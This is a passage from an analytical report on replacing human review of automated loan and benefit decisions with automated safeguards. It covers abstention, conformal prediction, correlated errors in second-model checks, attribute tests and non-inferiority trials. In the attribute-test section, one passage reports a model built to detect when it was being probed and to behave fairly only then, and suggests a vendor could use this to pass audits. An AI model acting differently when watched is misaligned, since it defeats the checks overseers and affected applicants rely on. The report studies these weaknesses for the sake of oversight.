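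Some popular measures have less support. The EDPS's checklist calls for showing reviewers a confidence score with each output, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference on average. The researchers are more hopeful about dividing a task between people and AI, but only three of their 106 experiments used a division fixed in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative.

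Organisations install automation because it outperforms people, and then ask people to check that it is working properly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and Green doubts that design can solve it. Green would therefore require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. The EDPS similarly says that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its operator has fixed it.

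Bainbridge's problem is less serious if the reviewer has a different job from the software. Suppose the invented lender stops spreading its 6,000 hours of review evenly. Instead, a simple program picks out the 10,000 refusals with signs of a data problem, such as no recorded income, and reviewers spend 36 minutes on each, including a call to the applicant. If these files contain 900 of the 1,500 wrongful refusals and reviewers correct 80% of them, 720 people benefit instead of 600, with the same total hours of review.

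These numbers are invented, and the lender would have to test them by planting errors and having cases decided again. The redesign also leaves 20,000 refusals that nobody reads, 600 of them wrongful. In the UK, those 20,000 refusals would be solely automated decisions, and the lender would have to offer each applicant an appeal to a person.

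## How automated safeguards work and where they fail

In the redesigned process, nobody reads 20,000 of the proposed refusals, and 600 of those are wrongful. Software could look for some of the 600. Operators can add automated safeguards at every stage, from the application form to the months after the decision. The table lists the main ones in the order they apply to a case.

| Safeguard | Input | Operation | Output | Function of review it could serve | Typical failure |
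|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | The form and outside records | Look for missing, impossible or conflicting values | A flag or a request for documents | Catching errors | A wrong value looks plausible |
| Hard limits and monotonic constraints | The proposed outcome, or the score while developers build it | Block certain outcomes, or force the score to move in a set direction | A blocked outcome or a better-behaved score | Catching errors | Nobody foresaw the situation |
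| Abstention | The score and its uncertainty | Withhold doubtful decisions | A case for a person | Discretion in unusual cases | The system is confident and wrong |
| Second model | The file and the first decision | Judge the case again | Agreement or an objection | Catching errors | Both models make the same mistake |
| Attribute tests | A file and an altered copy | Compare the two outcomes | Any difference between them | Catching unequal treatment | Other facts give the attribute away |
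| Generated reasons and advice | The decision, the rules and the file | Write an explanation | A notice | Giving reasons | The text justifies a wrong decision, or the advice does not work |
| Automatic reconsideration | A corrected value | Run the case again | A new decision | Hearing missing facts | The fact has no field |
| Drift monitoring | Totals over many cases | Compare them with an earlier period | An alarm or a stop | Catching faults that repeat | The fault was there from the start |

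None of these can answer for the result.

### Checks on the data and the score

An input check compares the form with other records before the system computes a score. It can look for fields that contradict each other, values that are out of date, and records that may belong to someone else with the same name. If it flags a problem, the software can ask the applicant for a document without involving staff. For the man with the severance payment, it would be enough for the software to ask a question whenever income is zero but the account holds enough to cover a year's spending.

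These checks miss wrong values that look normal. When a scoring model uses a customer's highest balance in place of an unreported credit limit, the lender receives a score that looks normal. In Allegheny County, faulty database queries returned zeros, but a single zero in a family's record looks normal too. A program would have had to count the zeros across all families to detect the fault.

A hard limit forbids certain outcomes whatever the score. An insurer might cap premium increases at renewal, or an agency might prevent its software from stopping a payment while a request for documents is open. The operator can test such a limit thoroughly because it is a fixed rule, but the rule protects people only in situations that its author thought of.

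A monotonic constraint restricts how a score can respond to an input. If two applicants differ only in income, for example, the one with the higher income must never get the worse score. Many credit models add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, and developers can enforce the constraint by rejecting any branch that would break this order. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compared constrained and unconstrained models of credit default on several datasets and found that the constraints reduced accuracy only slightly, and often hardly at all on large datasets.

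Borrowers benefit because reducing their debts cannot lower their score. But *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) warns that constraining the direction does not guarantee fairness, since error rates can still differ between groups. The assumed direction may also be wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) notes that exceptionally high incomes sometimes come from volatile self-employment, which can make repayment less likely. A constrained score also does not help the man with the severance payment, because a recorded income of zero should lower his score.

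### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Selective classification lets software leave some cases undecided. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines a system's coverage as the share of cases it decides, and its selective risk as the error rate among those cases. Reducing coverage usually reduces selective risk, because the cases the software still decides are the ones easiest for it to classify.

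Suppose the invented lender's software withholds its 6,000 lowest-confidence refusals for human review, and these include 600 of the 1,500 wrongful ones. The software decides the other 80% alone, with an error rate of 3.75%, down from 5% across all refusals. The cost of review falls from $600,000 to $120,000. But if reviewers still correct 40% of the wrongful refusals they see, they help only 240 people. That leaves 1,260 wrongly refused, compared with 900 when reviewers read every file. An operator that reports only the selective risk, here 3.75%, leaves out the 6,000 withheld cases.

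Abstention also affects some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that predictions tend to be least certain for under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain predictions can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. It can even reduce accuracy for the group that already had the lowest. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a deliberate abuse called "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve. A home buyer who waits three weeks for a reviewer may lose the house without being refused, so operators should record how long deferred applicants wait and who they are.

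### What conformal prediction guarantees

Someone has to choose how uncertain a case must be before the software withholds a decision. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past data, with a mathematical guarantee, and outputs a set of outcomes that the data do not rule out. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a version that a lender could use.

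The lender sets aside 999 past loans that it did not use to build its model. For each loan, it calculates a surprise score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new applicant contains every outcome with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives an applicant an 80% chance of repaying, the set contains only "repay", and if it gives a 20% chance, the set contains only "default". The software decides both cases. At 50%, the set contains both outcomes, and the case goes to a person.

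The guarantee is that P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the applicant's data, Y is the true outcome, C(X) is the set, and α is the error rate the lender will accept, here 10%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, as long as the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This follows because the new case's surprise is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the 999 old ones, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900.

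This probability applies to an applicant drawn at random, and it can hide large differences between groups. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of black patients, and the average would still be above 90%.

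An operator can extend the guarantee to groups it specifies in advance by calculating a separate cut-off for each group. With a 90% target, the method needs about ten past cases from a group before it can rule out any outcome, and many more before the cut-off is stable.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that extends the guarantee to each individual must produce sets too wide to be useful. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. The past data contain nobody with exactly the same details as a new applicant, so they cannot rule out that people exactly like her behave differently from people who merely resemble her.

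Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested the method on 15 datasets, including records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. With a 90% target, the sets included "default" for only 57.7% of the customers who did default, because the target was an average across all customers, most of whom repaid. Calculating separate cut-offs for defaulters and repayers raised this to 90.3%, but it also made more cases doubtful. Across all 15 datasets, the share that went to people rose from 12.5% to 38.3%, and to 71.9% in a more cautious version. At 38.3%, the invented lender would have to review 38,300 of its 100,000 applications, which is more than its total number of refusals.

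Selective labels are a more basic problem in lending. The cases the lender sets aside are all loans it approved, so they are not exchangeable with its new applicants. The random loans in Spain showed that approved borrowers can be much safer than applicants in general, so a guarantee calculated from approved loans provides little information about the people the lender is inclined to refuse.

### Why a second model may add little

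A second model could take the reviewer's place and check each refusal. How much it adds depends on how often it misses the same errors as the first checker. If the two miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two automated checkers each miss 10% of wrongful refusals. If their misses are independent, 1% of wrongful refusals get past both, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. Of the invented lender's 1,500 wrongful refusals, one checker would miss 150, two independent checkers would miss 15, and two correlated checkers would miss about 83.

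*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study 15 open language models that judged whether claims were true. A simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Comparison with a second model exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors, close to the 45% in the example with a correlation of 0.5. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of classifier, that share did not fall.

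Other studies have found that models' errors also overlap in different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for legal questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

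Larger panels of models do not solve the problem. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. In the Colombian study, the best model also beat a vote among 15 models, 90.5% to 84.3%.

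No method of choosing among several models' answers can help when every answer is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), though the small number of failures makes the percentage imprecise.

Errors will probably not become more independent as models improve, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. They also found that a model acting as judge overrated weaker models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. Accuracy still helps, because two checkers can never share more errors than the more accurate one makes. An operator choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

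Giving the second model different information may help more. If both models read the same form, and it wrongly lists an income of zero, both get the same wrong figure. A checker with access to payroll or pension records could detect the mistake, even if it were the same model as the first.

Checking for contradictions takes fewer resources. The operator asks each model separately whether an applicant meets a rule and whether the applicant fails to meet it. A model that answers yes to both must have made a mistake, and the operator can tell without knowing the right answer. But Gorbett and colleagues found that in many shared errors, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. This check cannot distinguish those errors from correct answers.

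Shared errors can also affect the same person at more than one operator. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas employers choosing at random would have left out fewer than 1%. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so this is not an error rate, but it suggests that an applicant wrongly refused by one employer's model may be refused by other employers' models too.

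### Changing a fact that should not matter

In an attribute test, the operator copies a file, changes one fact that should be irrelevant, and runs both versions through the system. The experiment with refused mortgage applications described earlier worked this way. The operator doesn't need to know who would have repaid, so the test avoids the selective labels problem. An operator can run the test on thousands of old files before launch, or on each new refusal before sending the notice.

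Language models complicate the test because they may give different answers to the same file. The operator therefore has to compare how many decisions change in each direction. If changing the attribute in 1,000 files turns 30 approvals into refusals and 28 refusals into approvals, the model is probably just inconsistent. If the numbers are 60 and 10, the attribute is probably affecting the outcome.

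Passing an attribute test is weaker evidence than failing one. If the operator changes an applicant's name but leaves the school and the address, the model may still infer the person's background from those. Someone also has to decide which facts are irrelevant, and the test will miss a wrong refusal that has nothing to do with the chosen attribute, because both versions will be refused. Altered files can also look artificial, so a model may be able to detect the test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes work from 2020 in which researchers built a model that recognised when an explanation method was probing it and behaved fairly only then. A vendor could conceivably use the same trick to pass an attribute test.

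### Explanations of wrong decisions

Explanations of a model's decisions can be used to look for mistakes. Three common methods vary the facts of a case and observe how the model's output changes. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the outcome. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour in similar cases, to show which facts push the score up or down. Anchors looks for a few facts that nearly always lead to the same outcome.

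Freiesleben and colleagues show that none of these methods can establish that a particular decision was wrong. For example, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. That seems absurd, and the model may well be wrong about someone similar to the applicant, but it could still be right about her. The researchers prove versions of this result for all three methods, even assuming that the applicant's sense of what is reasonable is correct. Since most models make mistakes somewhere near any given case, finding such a mistake is a weak reason to reverse a decision.

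Explanations also depend on which model the operator chose. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports that several trained models were about equally accurate, but their explanations differed on which factors mattered most.

A language model that explains a decision can make a wrong decision more convincing. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), language models explained a monitoring system's diagnoses of 260 incidents in an industrial setting. The system misdiagnosed 26 of them, and every explanation of those 26 that passed the automatic checks repeated the wrong cause. The checks required this because they tested whether the text matched the system's diagnosis. An operator that checks its refusal letters in the same way will approve well-written letters about wrongful refusals.

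*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict what the models will do in other cases. But the explanations sometimes named a factor that had no influence on the answer or left out one that did. Even an accurate explanation of a model's behaviour does not show whether the decision was right.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that justify reversing a decision: incorrect data, relevant facts outside the model's inputs, and disagreement between equally good models. Software can check for disagreement without human involvement. A lender could train ten versions of its scoring model that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point. If three would approve an applicant and seven would refuse, at least three of the ten are wrong, whichever answer is right, so a lender that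 picked one version at random would have at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one. The check works only if the data are correct, and it would miss an error shared by all ten versions.

### Advice that does not work

Notices may also advise people on how to get a different result. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested such explanations with 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including those for food aid, public housing and student aid in the United States. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to refuse them. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again.

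The study counted an explanation as successful if changing the facts it cited could reverse the refusal. When a refusal had two or more independent reasons, the strongest commercial models succeeded in 92% to 99% of cases, and small open models in 23% to 70%. With four or more reasons, the average for the commercial models fell to 84%. All the weaker models did better when told to list every rule behind the refusal.

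A second model can catch bad advice in an explanation if the operator asks it the right question. In one study, GPT-6 Luna identified the failures almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, but did little better than chance when asked whether the stated reasons were correct. An operator whose rules are in code can do better still by changing the facts in the case file as the explanation advises and rerunning the case before sending the explanation. This would have exposed many failures in the study, because the specific changes an explanation proposed often did not work, even when it cited enough facts.

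Some applicants who are refused a benefit can do nothing to change the result, and the software needs to be able to tell them so. In the study, facts that the applicant could not reasonably change were enough for a refusal in 45% to 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons, depending on the programme. These percentages are based on all the combinations of facts in the study, so the shares among real applicants may differ.

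### Running the case again

If the data behind a decision are wrong, the applicant needs to see them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes Aisha, whose bank refuses her a loan because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that a lower ratio would have led to approval, she can work out that its figure is wrong. But the bank might mention only some other change that would have been enough, and she would not discover the error. The paper recommends showing her all the data used in the decision, so that she can correct the mistake and the bank can run her application again.

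Software can handle most of the correction process. It sends the refused applicant the values it used, accepts a correction with a supporting document, reruns the case and issues a new decision. Freiesleben and colleagues would go further and let people enter alternative values to see how the result changes. They recognise that this could expose a lender's trade secrets. It would also help dishonest applicants find out which false figure to enter.

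The main weakness of automatic reconsideration is that someone has to notice the error, and people with little time or little understanding of the form are less likely to. The operator must also decide whether software or staff should check submitted documents. Software that accepts anything resembling a payslip will accept forgeries, but reconsideration is no longer automatic if an employee has to check every correction. A sensible compromise is to let software accept corrections it can confirm with the original source, such as a pension office, and send the rest to staff.

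### Watching for drift and stopping

Drift is a change over time in the applicants, the data or the relationship between the data and the outcome. To detect drift, a monitoring program compares recent totals with those from a period when the system worked well, and stops the system if they differ too much.

If the invented lender decides 400 applications a day and refuses 30%, it will refuse an average of 120 a day. With only chance variation, the number would be between about 92 and 148 on nearly every day. If a broken data feed raises the refusal rate to 40%, the lender will refuse about 160 applications, and the program will probably stop the system that evening. But a fault that adds five wrongful refusals a day would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Over 250 working days it would affect 1,250 people, nearly as many as the system already refuses wrongly. Adding up the refusals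 over several weeks would make such a fault easier to detect, as long as the mix of applicants stays the same.

Monitoring outcomes takes longer, because defaults appear months after a loan. Singh and colleagues suggest updating the conformal cut-offs as new outcomes arrive, which can correct for small changes. However, these outcomes come only from people the lender approved, and a system that has wrongly refused the same kind of applicant from the start will show no drift.

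Stopping an automated system protects people only if the operator has planned what happens next. An agency can continue to pay existing benefits until it has fixed the fault. A lender that stops its software would still have 400 applicants a day to decide on. The four reviewers in the earlier example can together read about 136 files a day, so the queue would grow by about 264 a day. The lender would be under pressure to turn the system back on before anyone understood the fault.

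### Facts the system was not built to receive

Several of these safeguards need staff to work properly. Abstention only moves a case to a person, so its value depends on how well that person decides. Staff also have to resolve conflicting records that software cannot confirm, and take over after a stop. Hard limits, monotonic constraints and attribute tests can run without anyone reviewing each case, but people have to write and update them.

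All of these automated safeguards can use only the facts that the system already receives, unless the operator has built a channel for outside facts. Even a perfect second reader of the same files could not help the 900 applicants whom the invented lender wrongly refused because of missing facts.

The simplest way to let people respond to a refusal is to offer a text box and an upload button before it takes effect. Current language models can read what people send. In the Austrian bank's prototype, Claude found most of the known policy exceptions in the loan files, which is probably harder than finding the amount and date in a letter about a severance payment. The model also needs the operator's rules. In Arunkumar V's study, the best open model gave useful explanations for 97% of refusals when it was given the policy and 58% when it was not.

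Deciding how much a new fact should count is harder. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that operators usually have no model of how arbitrary evidence changes the chance of repayment, so applicants have to argue their case. The language model could turn the evidence into a value that the existing score can use, for example by converting the severance payment into a monthly income until the pension starts. The operator can check each step, but this works only for facts that fit an existing field. Alternatively, the language model could judge whether the evidence outweighs the score. This would cover more situations, but there may be too few similar cases to show whether its judgments are good, and they might depend more on how persuasive a letter is than on whether it is true.

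Suppose a third of the lender's 900 applicants with missing facts use the channel, and the software accepts 80% of their evidence. Another 240 people then get the loans they qualified for. If 5% of the 28,500 correctly refused applicants also write in, and the software wrongly accepts the evidence of one in ten of them, the lender makes about 143 bad loans. The lender could reduce both wrongful refusals and bad loans by letting the software approve only when it can confirm the new fact with an independent source, and sending every other letter to a person who can phone the applicant.

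## How equivalence could be tested

Every rate in the last example is an assumption, and few lenders could replace them with their own measurements. A lender that wants to drop its reviewers should first measure how many people end up wrongly refused under each arrangement. It should also decide beforehand what result would justify the change.

Drug companies face a similar problem when they want to show that a new treatment works about as well as an old one. They use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new treatment is worse by more than a fixed margin. Operators need the same kind of test, because equivalent protection means protection that is no worse. A strict equivalence test would also fail a safeguard for being much better, which would make little sense here. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a method for deciding whether a language model can stand in for human raters. In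 its simulations, a model better than the humans passed 98.4% of the time under a non-inferiority rule and 3.0% of the time under an equivalence rule.

### Which human review to compare with

The lender could compare its safeguards with review as its staff carry it out now, or with meaningful review as the rules intend it.

Current practice is arguably the right baseline, because it is what applicants would lose. If 3% of proposed refusals end as wrongful refusals under human review and 2% would under safeguards, applicants gain from the switch, even if ideal reviewers would have left only 1%. Human decisions can be a low standard. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes criminal courts in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge is inconsistent from day to day. When decisions vary that much, the baseline has to be an average over many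 reviewers and several months.

However, operators control the quality of their own review. Suppose the invented lender has cut each review from 12 minutes to one, and its reviewers now correct only 75 of the 1,500 wrongful refusals. That leaves 1,425, or 4.75% of the 30,000 proposed refusals. Without reviewers, the rate would be 5%. If the lender allows its safeguards to be up to half a percentage point worse than review, any rate up to 5.25% is acceptable. It could dismiss the reviewers, put nothing in their place and still meet the standard.

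Drug regulators guard against this by also requiring evidence that the new treatment is better than none. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains how to choose a margin that preserves part of the old treatment's benefit. If past trials put that benefit between 10 and 16 units, a margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%, of it. The lender's 12-minute reviews reduce wrongful refusals from 5% to 3%, a benefit of 2 percentage points, so a margin of half a point would preserve 75% of it. The one-minute reviews reduce wrongful refusals by a quarter of a point, so a half-point margin would preserve none of that benefit.

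Protection can also decline over several rounds of testing. If each new version of the safeguards is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last, the rate of wrongful refusals could rise from 3% to 4.5% in three upgrades without any version failing its test. The lender should therefore keep comparing new versions with the original human review.

The best approach is probably to measure both baselines. A small team with plenty of time and permission to phone applicants could review a random sample of files to the standard the rules were meant to set. If 1% of decisions are still wrongful after this team's review and 3% after ordinary review, then safeguards that leave 3% match the current service but fall well short of meaningful review. Where the law requires meaningful review, 1% is the fairer baseline, because a glance at the file doesn't meet that requirement. Where no law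 requires review, improving on current practice is a real gain, as long as the operator makes clear that it has shown only that improvement.

### What to count and who decides

The main outcome should be the share of proposed refusals that are wrongful and still stand after every protection, including appeals, has had time to work. The lender should separately measure wrongful approvals and how long people wait.

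The European Medicines Agency's draft says drug companies should normally analyse all the patients they randomised, including those who stopped treatment. Similarly, a lender should keep counting applicants whose files the software set aside and those who gave up when it asked for another document. Otherwise, safeguards could appear to reduce errors by deterring applicants with difficult cases.

To find the wrongful refusals, the lender needs people to decide the cases again. They should not know the first outcome or whether a reviewer or the safeguards handled the file, and their employer should have no stake in the result. They must also be able to contact applicants. In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,500 wrongful refusals resulted from facts missing from the file. People who only read the files would find just the other 600, which the reviewers had corrected, and would conclude that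 the reviewers had missed nothing.

Re-adjudicators who miss errors also make the two arrangements look more alike than they are. Suppose 3% of refusals are still wrongful after human review, 4% are still wrongful under the safeguards, and the margin is one point. A trial with 4,600 refusals in each arm should pass these safeguards only 2.5% of the time. But if the re-adjudicators notice only half the errors, they will see rates of about 1.5% and 2%, and the safeguards will pass about 45% of the time. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. Careless work makes it harder to show that a treatment is better in an ordinary trial, but makes it easier to succeed in a non-inferiority trial. The lender can check for this by planting errors in the re-adjudicators' files.

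A language model would be a much cheaper judge, but it may miss the same errors as a safeguard built on a similar model. It may also reflect some people's standards more than others'. *AltRA-Test* found that its test favoured a model that labelled like the larger group of human raters, so the lender would need to test the model against each group of re-adjudicators separately.

### The margin and the number of cases

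The margin is easier to judge as a number of people. For the invented lender, half a percentage point means up to 150 more people wrongly refused each year. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* already required both clinical and statistical reasons for a margin and warned that no rule covers every situation. The new draft, which would replace it, recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, so a lender might consult groups that represent borrowers. The draft does not let companies use a treatment's expected advantages elsewhere to justify a wider margin. By the same reasoning, a lender could not justify a wider margin by saying that software is cheaper or faster.

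The number of refusals needed in each arm of the trial is

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / δ².

Here p1 and p2 are the expected rates of wrongful refusal with reviewers and with safeguards, and δ is the margin. Setting zα to 1.96 gives safeguards that are worse by exactly the margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Setting zβ to 0.84 gives equally good safeguards an 80% chance of passing. With both rates at 3% and a margin of half a percentage point, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0582 / 0.005², or about 18,300 refusals per arm. Halving the margin would require four times as many refusals.

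| Margin | Extra wrongful refusals allowed per year | Share of review's benefit kept | Refusals per arm | Time to collect both arms | Time for a group with 10% of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 75 | 87.5% | 73,100 | 5 years | 49 years |
| 0.5 points | 150 | 75% | 18,300 | 15 months | 12 years |
| 1 point | 300 | 50% | 4,600 | Under 4 months | 3 years |

If re-adjudicating each case takes an hour, at the same hourly cost as the $20 reviews, the trial with a half-point margin costs about $3.7 million, enough to pay for six years of human review. With a one-point margin, it costs about $920,000. At these costs, a lender of this size might sensibly keep its reviewers unless it can use one of the cheaper designs described below.

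After the trial, the lender calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates. The safeguards pass if the whole interval is below the margin. With 18,300 refusals per arm, the interval extends about 0.35 points on either side of the observed difference. If 3.0% of refusals are wrongful after human review and 3.1% are wrongful after the safeguards, the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.45 points and the safeguards pass. If the safeguards' rate is 3.2% instead, the upper end is 0.55 points and they fail.

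A lender might instead run a small trial and report no significant difference. Suppose it re-adjudicates 500 refusals per arm and finds 15 wrongful ones with reviewers and 20 with safeguards. The difference is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 3.3 points. The safeguards could be slightly better than reviewers, or leave nearly 1,000 more people wrongly refused each year. The smaller the trial, the more likely a lender is to find no significant difference, so this result alone is not evidence of equivalent protection.

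### Small groups

An average can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose the safeguards raise the wrongful refusal rate from 3% to 6% for a group that makes up 10% of applicants and of refusals, and reduce it to 2.7% for everyone else. The overall rate stays at 3%, but 90 more people in the group are wrongly refused each year.

A trial with 18,300 refusals per arm includes only about 1,830 from this group. The smallest margin the lender can test for the group with the same power is therefore about 1.6 points, so its safeguards could pass even if they left the group with a rate well above 4%. To test the half-point margin, the lender would need 18,300 refusals from the group in each arm, which would take 12 years to collect. Even if its safeguards are as good as its reviewers, a lender with an 80% chance of passing for each of five groups has only about a 33% chance of passing for all five.

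Lenders will be tempted to choose whatever margin they have the resources to test. The European Medicines Agency's draft calls this bad practice and says that companies should instead admit they cannot show what the standard requires. A lender that cannot show this for a group has not shown equivalent protection for it. The lender may also be unable to keep human review for that group alone, because treating applicants differently by ethnicity, for example, could be unlawful. It might have to keep review for everyone, or for a neutral category such as applicants with irregular incomes.

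### Why repayment records are not enough

Lenders' repayment records cover only the people they approved, a problem known as selective labels, so these records cannot replace re-adjudication. Collecting more of them does not help.

Repayment data on loans that reviewers approve against the software's judgment can be especially misleading. Suppose the invented lender's reviewers approve 600 applicants whom the software would have refused, and 95% of them repay. The other 29,400, whom the reviewers also refused, might have repaid at a lower rate, because the reviewers chose the 600 after seeing something reassuring, perhaps in an unrecorded phone call. If the safeguards would approve a different 600, the lender has no repayment data for most of them.

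Re-adjudication avoids the problem because someone can check whether an applicant met the lender's criteria without making a loan. But it doesn't test the criteria themselves. To find out whether the score or a reviewer predicts repayment better, the lender needs outcomes for at least some people whom one of them would refuse.

### Study designs

The least risky design is a silent parallel run, in which reviewers decide as usual while the safeguards process the same files without affecting the decisions, and reviewers must not see the safeguards' results. Researchers in Sweden used a similar design in ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening trial. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists did not see the AI's results, but a scan with a high AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had selected it. The researchers could therefore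 follow up the AI's suspicions as well as the radiologists'. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both were non-inferior to two radiologists.

Comparing two methods on the same files takes far fewer cases. If the lender's reviewers and safeguards each catch 40% of wrongful refusals independently, 48% of wrongful refusals, or 2.4% of all proposed refusals, will be caught by only one of the two. Replacing the bracket in the formula with 0.024 gives a total of about 7,500 files for a half-point margin, instead of 36,600. Most of these files need no re-adjudication, because a file on which both methods agree adds nothing to the difference between them. Experts would have to examine about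 180 wrongful refusals that only one method caught, plus any correct refusals that only one method reversed.

A silent run cannot test safeguards that depend on the applicant's response, such as a request for a missing document or an easier appeal. To test these, the lender has to assign cases at random to reviewers or safeguards, then have each case re-adjudicated by someone who doesn't know which handled it. Reviewers should have the same workload as before. If half the files go to software and the reviewers use the spare time to read the rest more carefully, the trial will compare the safeguards with better review than the lender normally provides.

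*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of this kind, the MASAI trial in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported breast screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect cancers. Reading work fell by 44%. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings after being missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The margin allowed a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the upper limit of the interval was 18% higher, so the AI arm passed narrowly.

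MASAI is weaker evidence for removing people altogether, since a radiologist still read every scan. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. But many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so the researchers could find errors more easily than lenders, whose wrongful refusals mostly stay hidden.

The planted errors that the lender can use to test its reviewers also greatly reduce the number of files needed for comparisons. Real wrongful refusals make up only 5% of the lender's files, so catching 30% of them instead of 40% raises the rate of uncaught wrongful refusals by half a percentage point. With about 380 planted files per arm, the lender can test directly for the 10-point difference in the catch rate. It could do this even for a small group, although planted errors have the same limits here as in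 tests of reviewers.

A lender that assigns files to reviewers at random can use differences between lenient and strict reviewers to learn about repayment. Researchers have used this approach to study bail.

### Evidence from bail decisions

Bail decisions have the same selective labels problem as loans. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants before trial and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can have an algorithm pick the ten it would jail as the riskiest and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's group commits fewer crimes, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge at the same jailing rate.

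In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to deal with selective labels. In their simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The gains covered all categories of crime and could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. These are upper figures, and no court let the algorithm decide. With this approach, a lender whose most lenient reviewer approves only 4% of proposed refusals would learn nothing about how the other 96% would have repaid.

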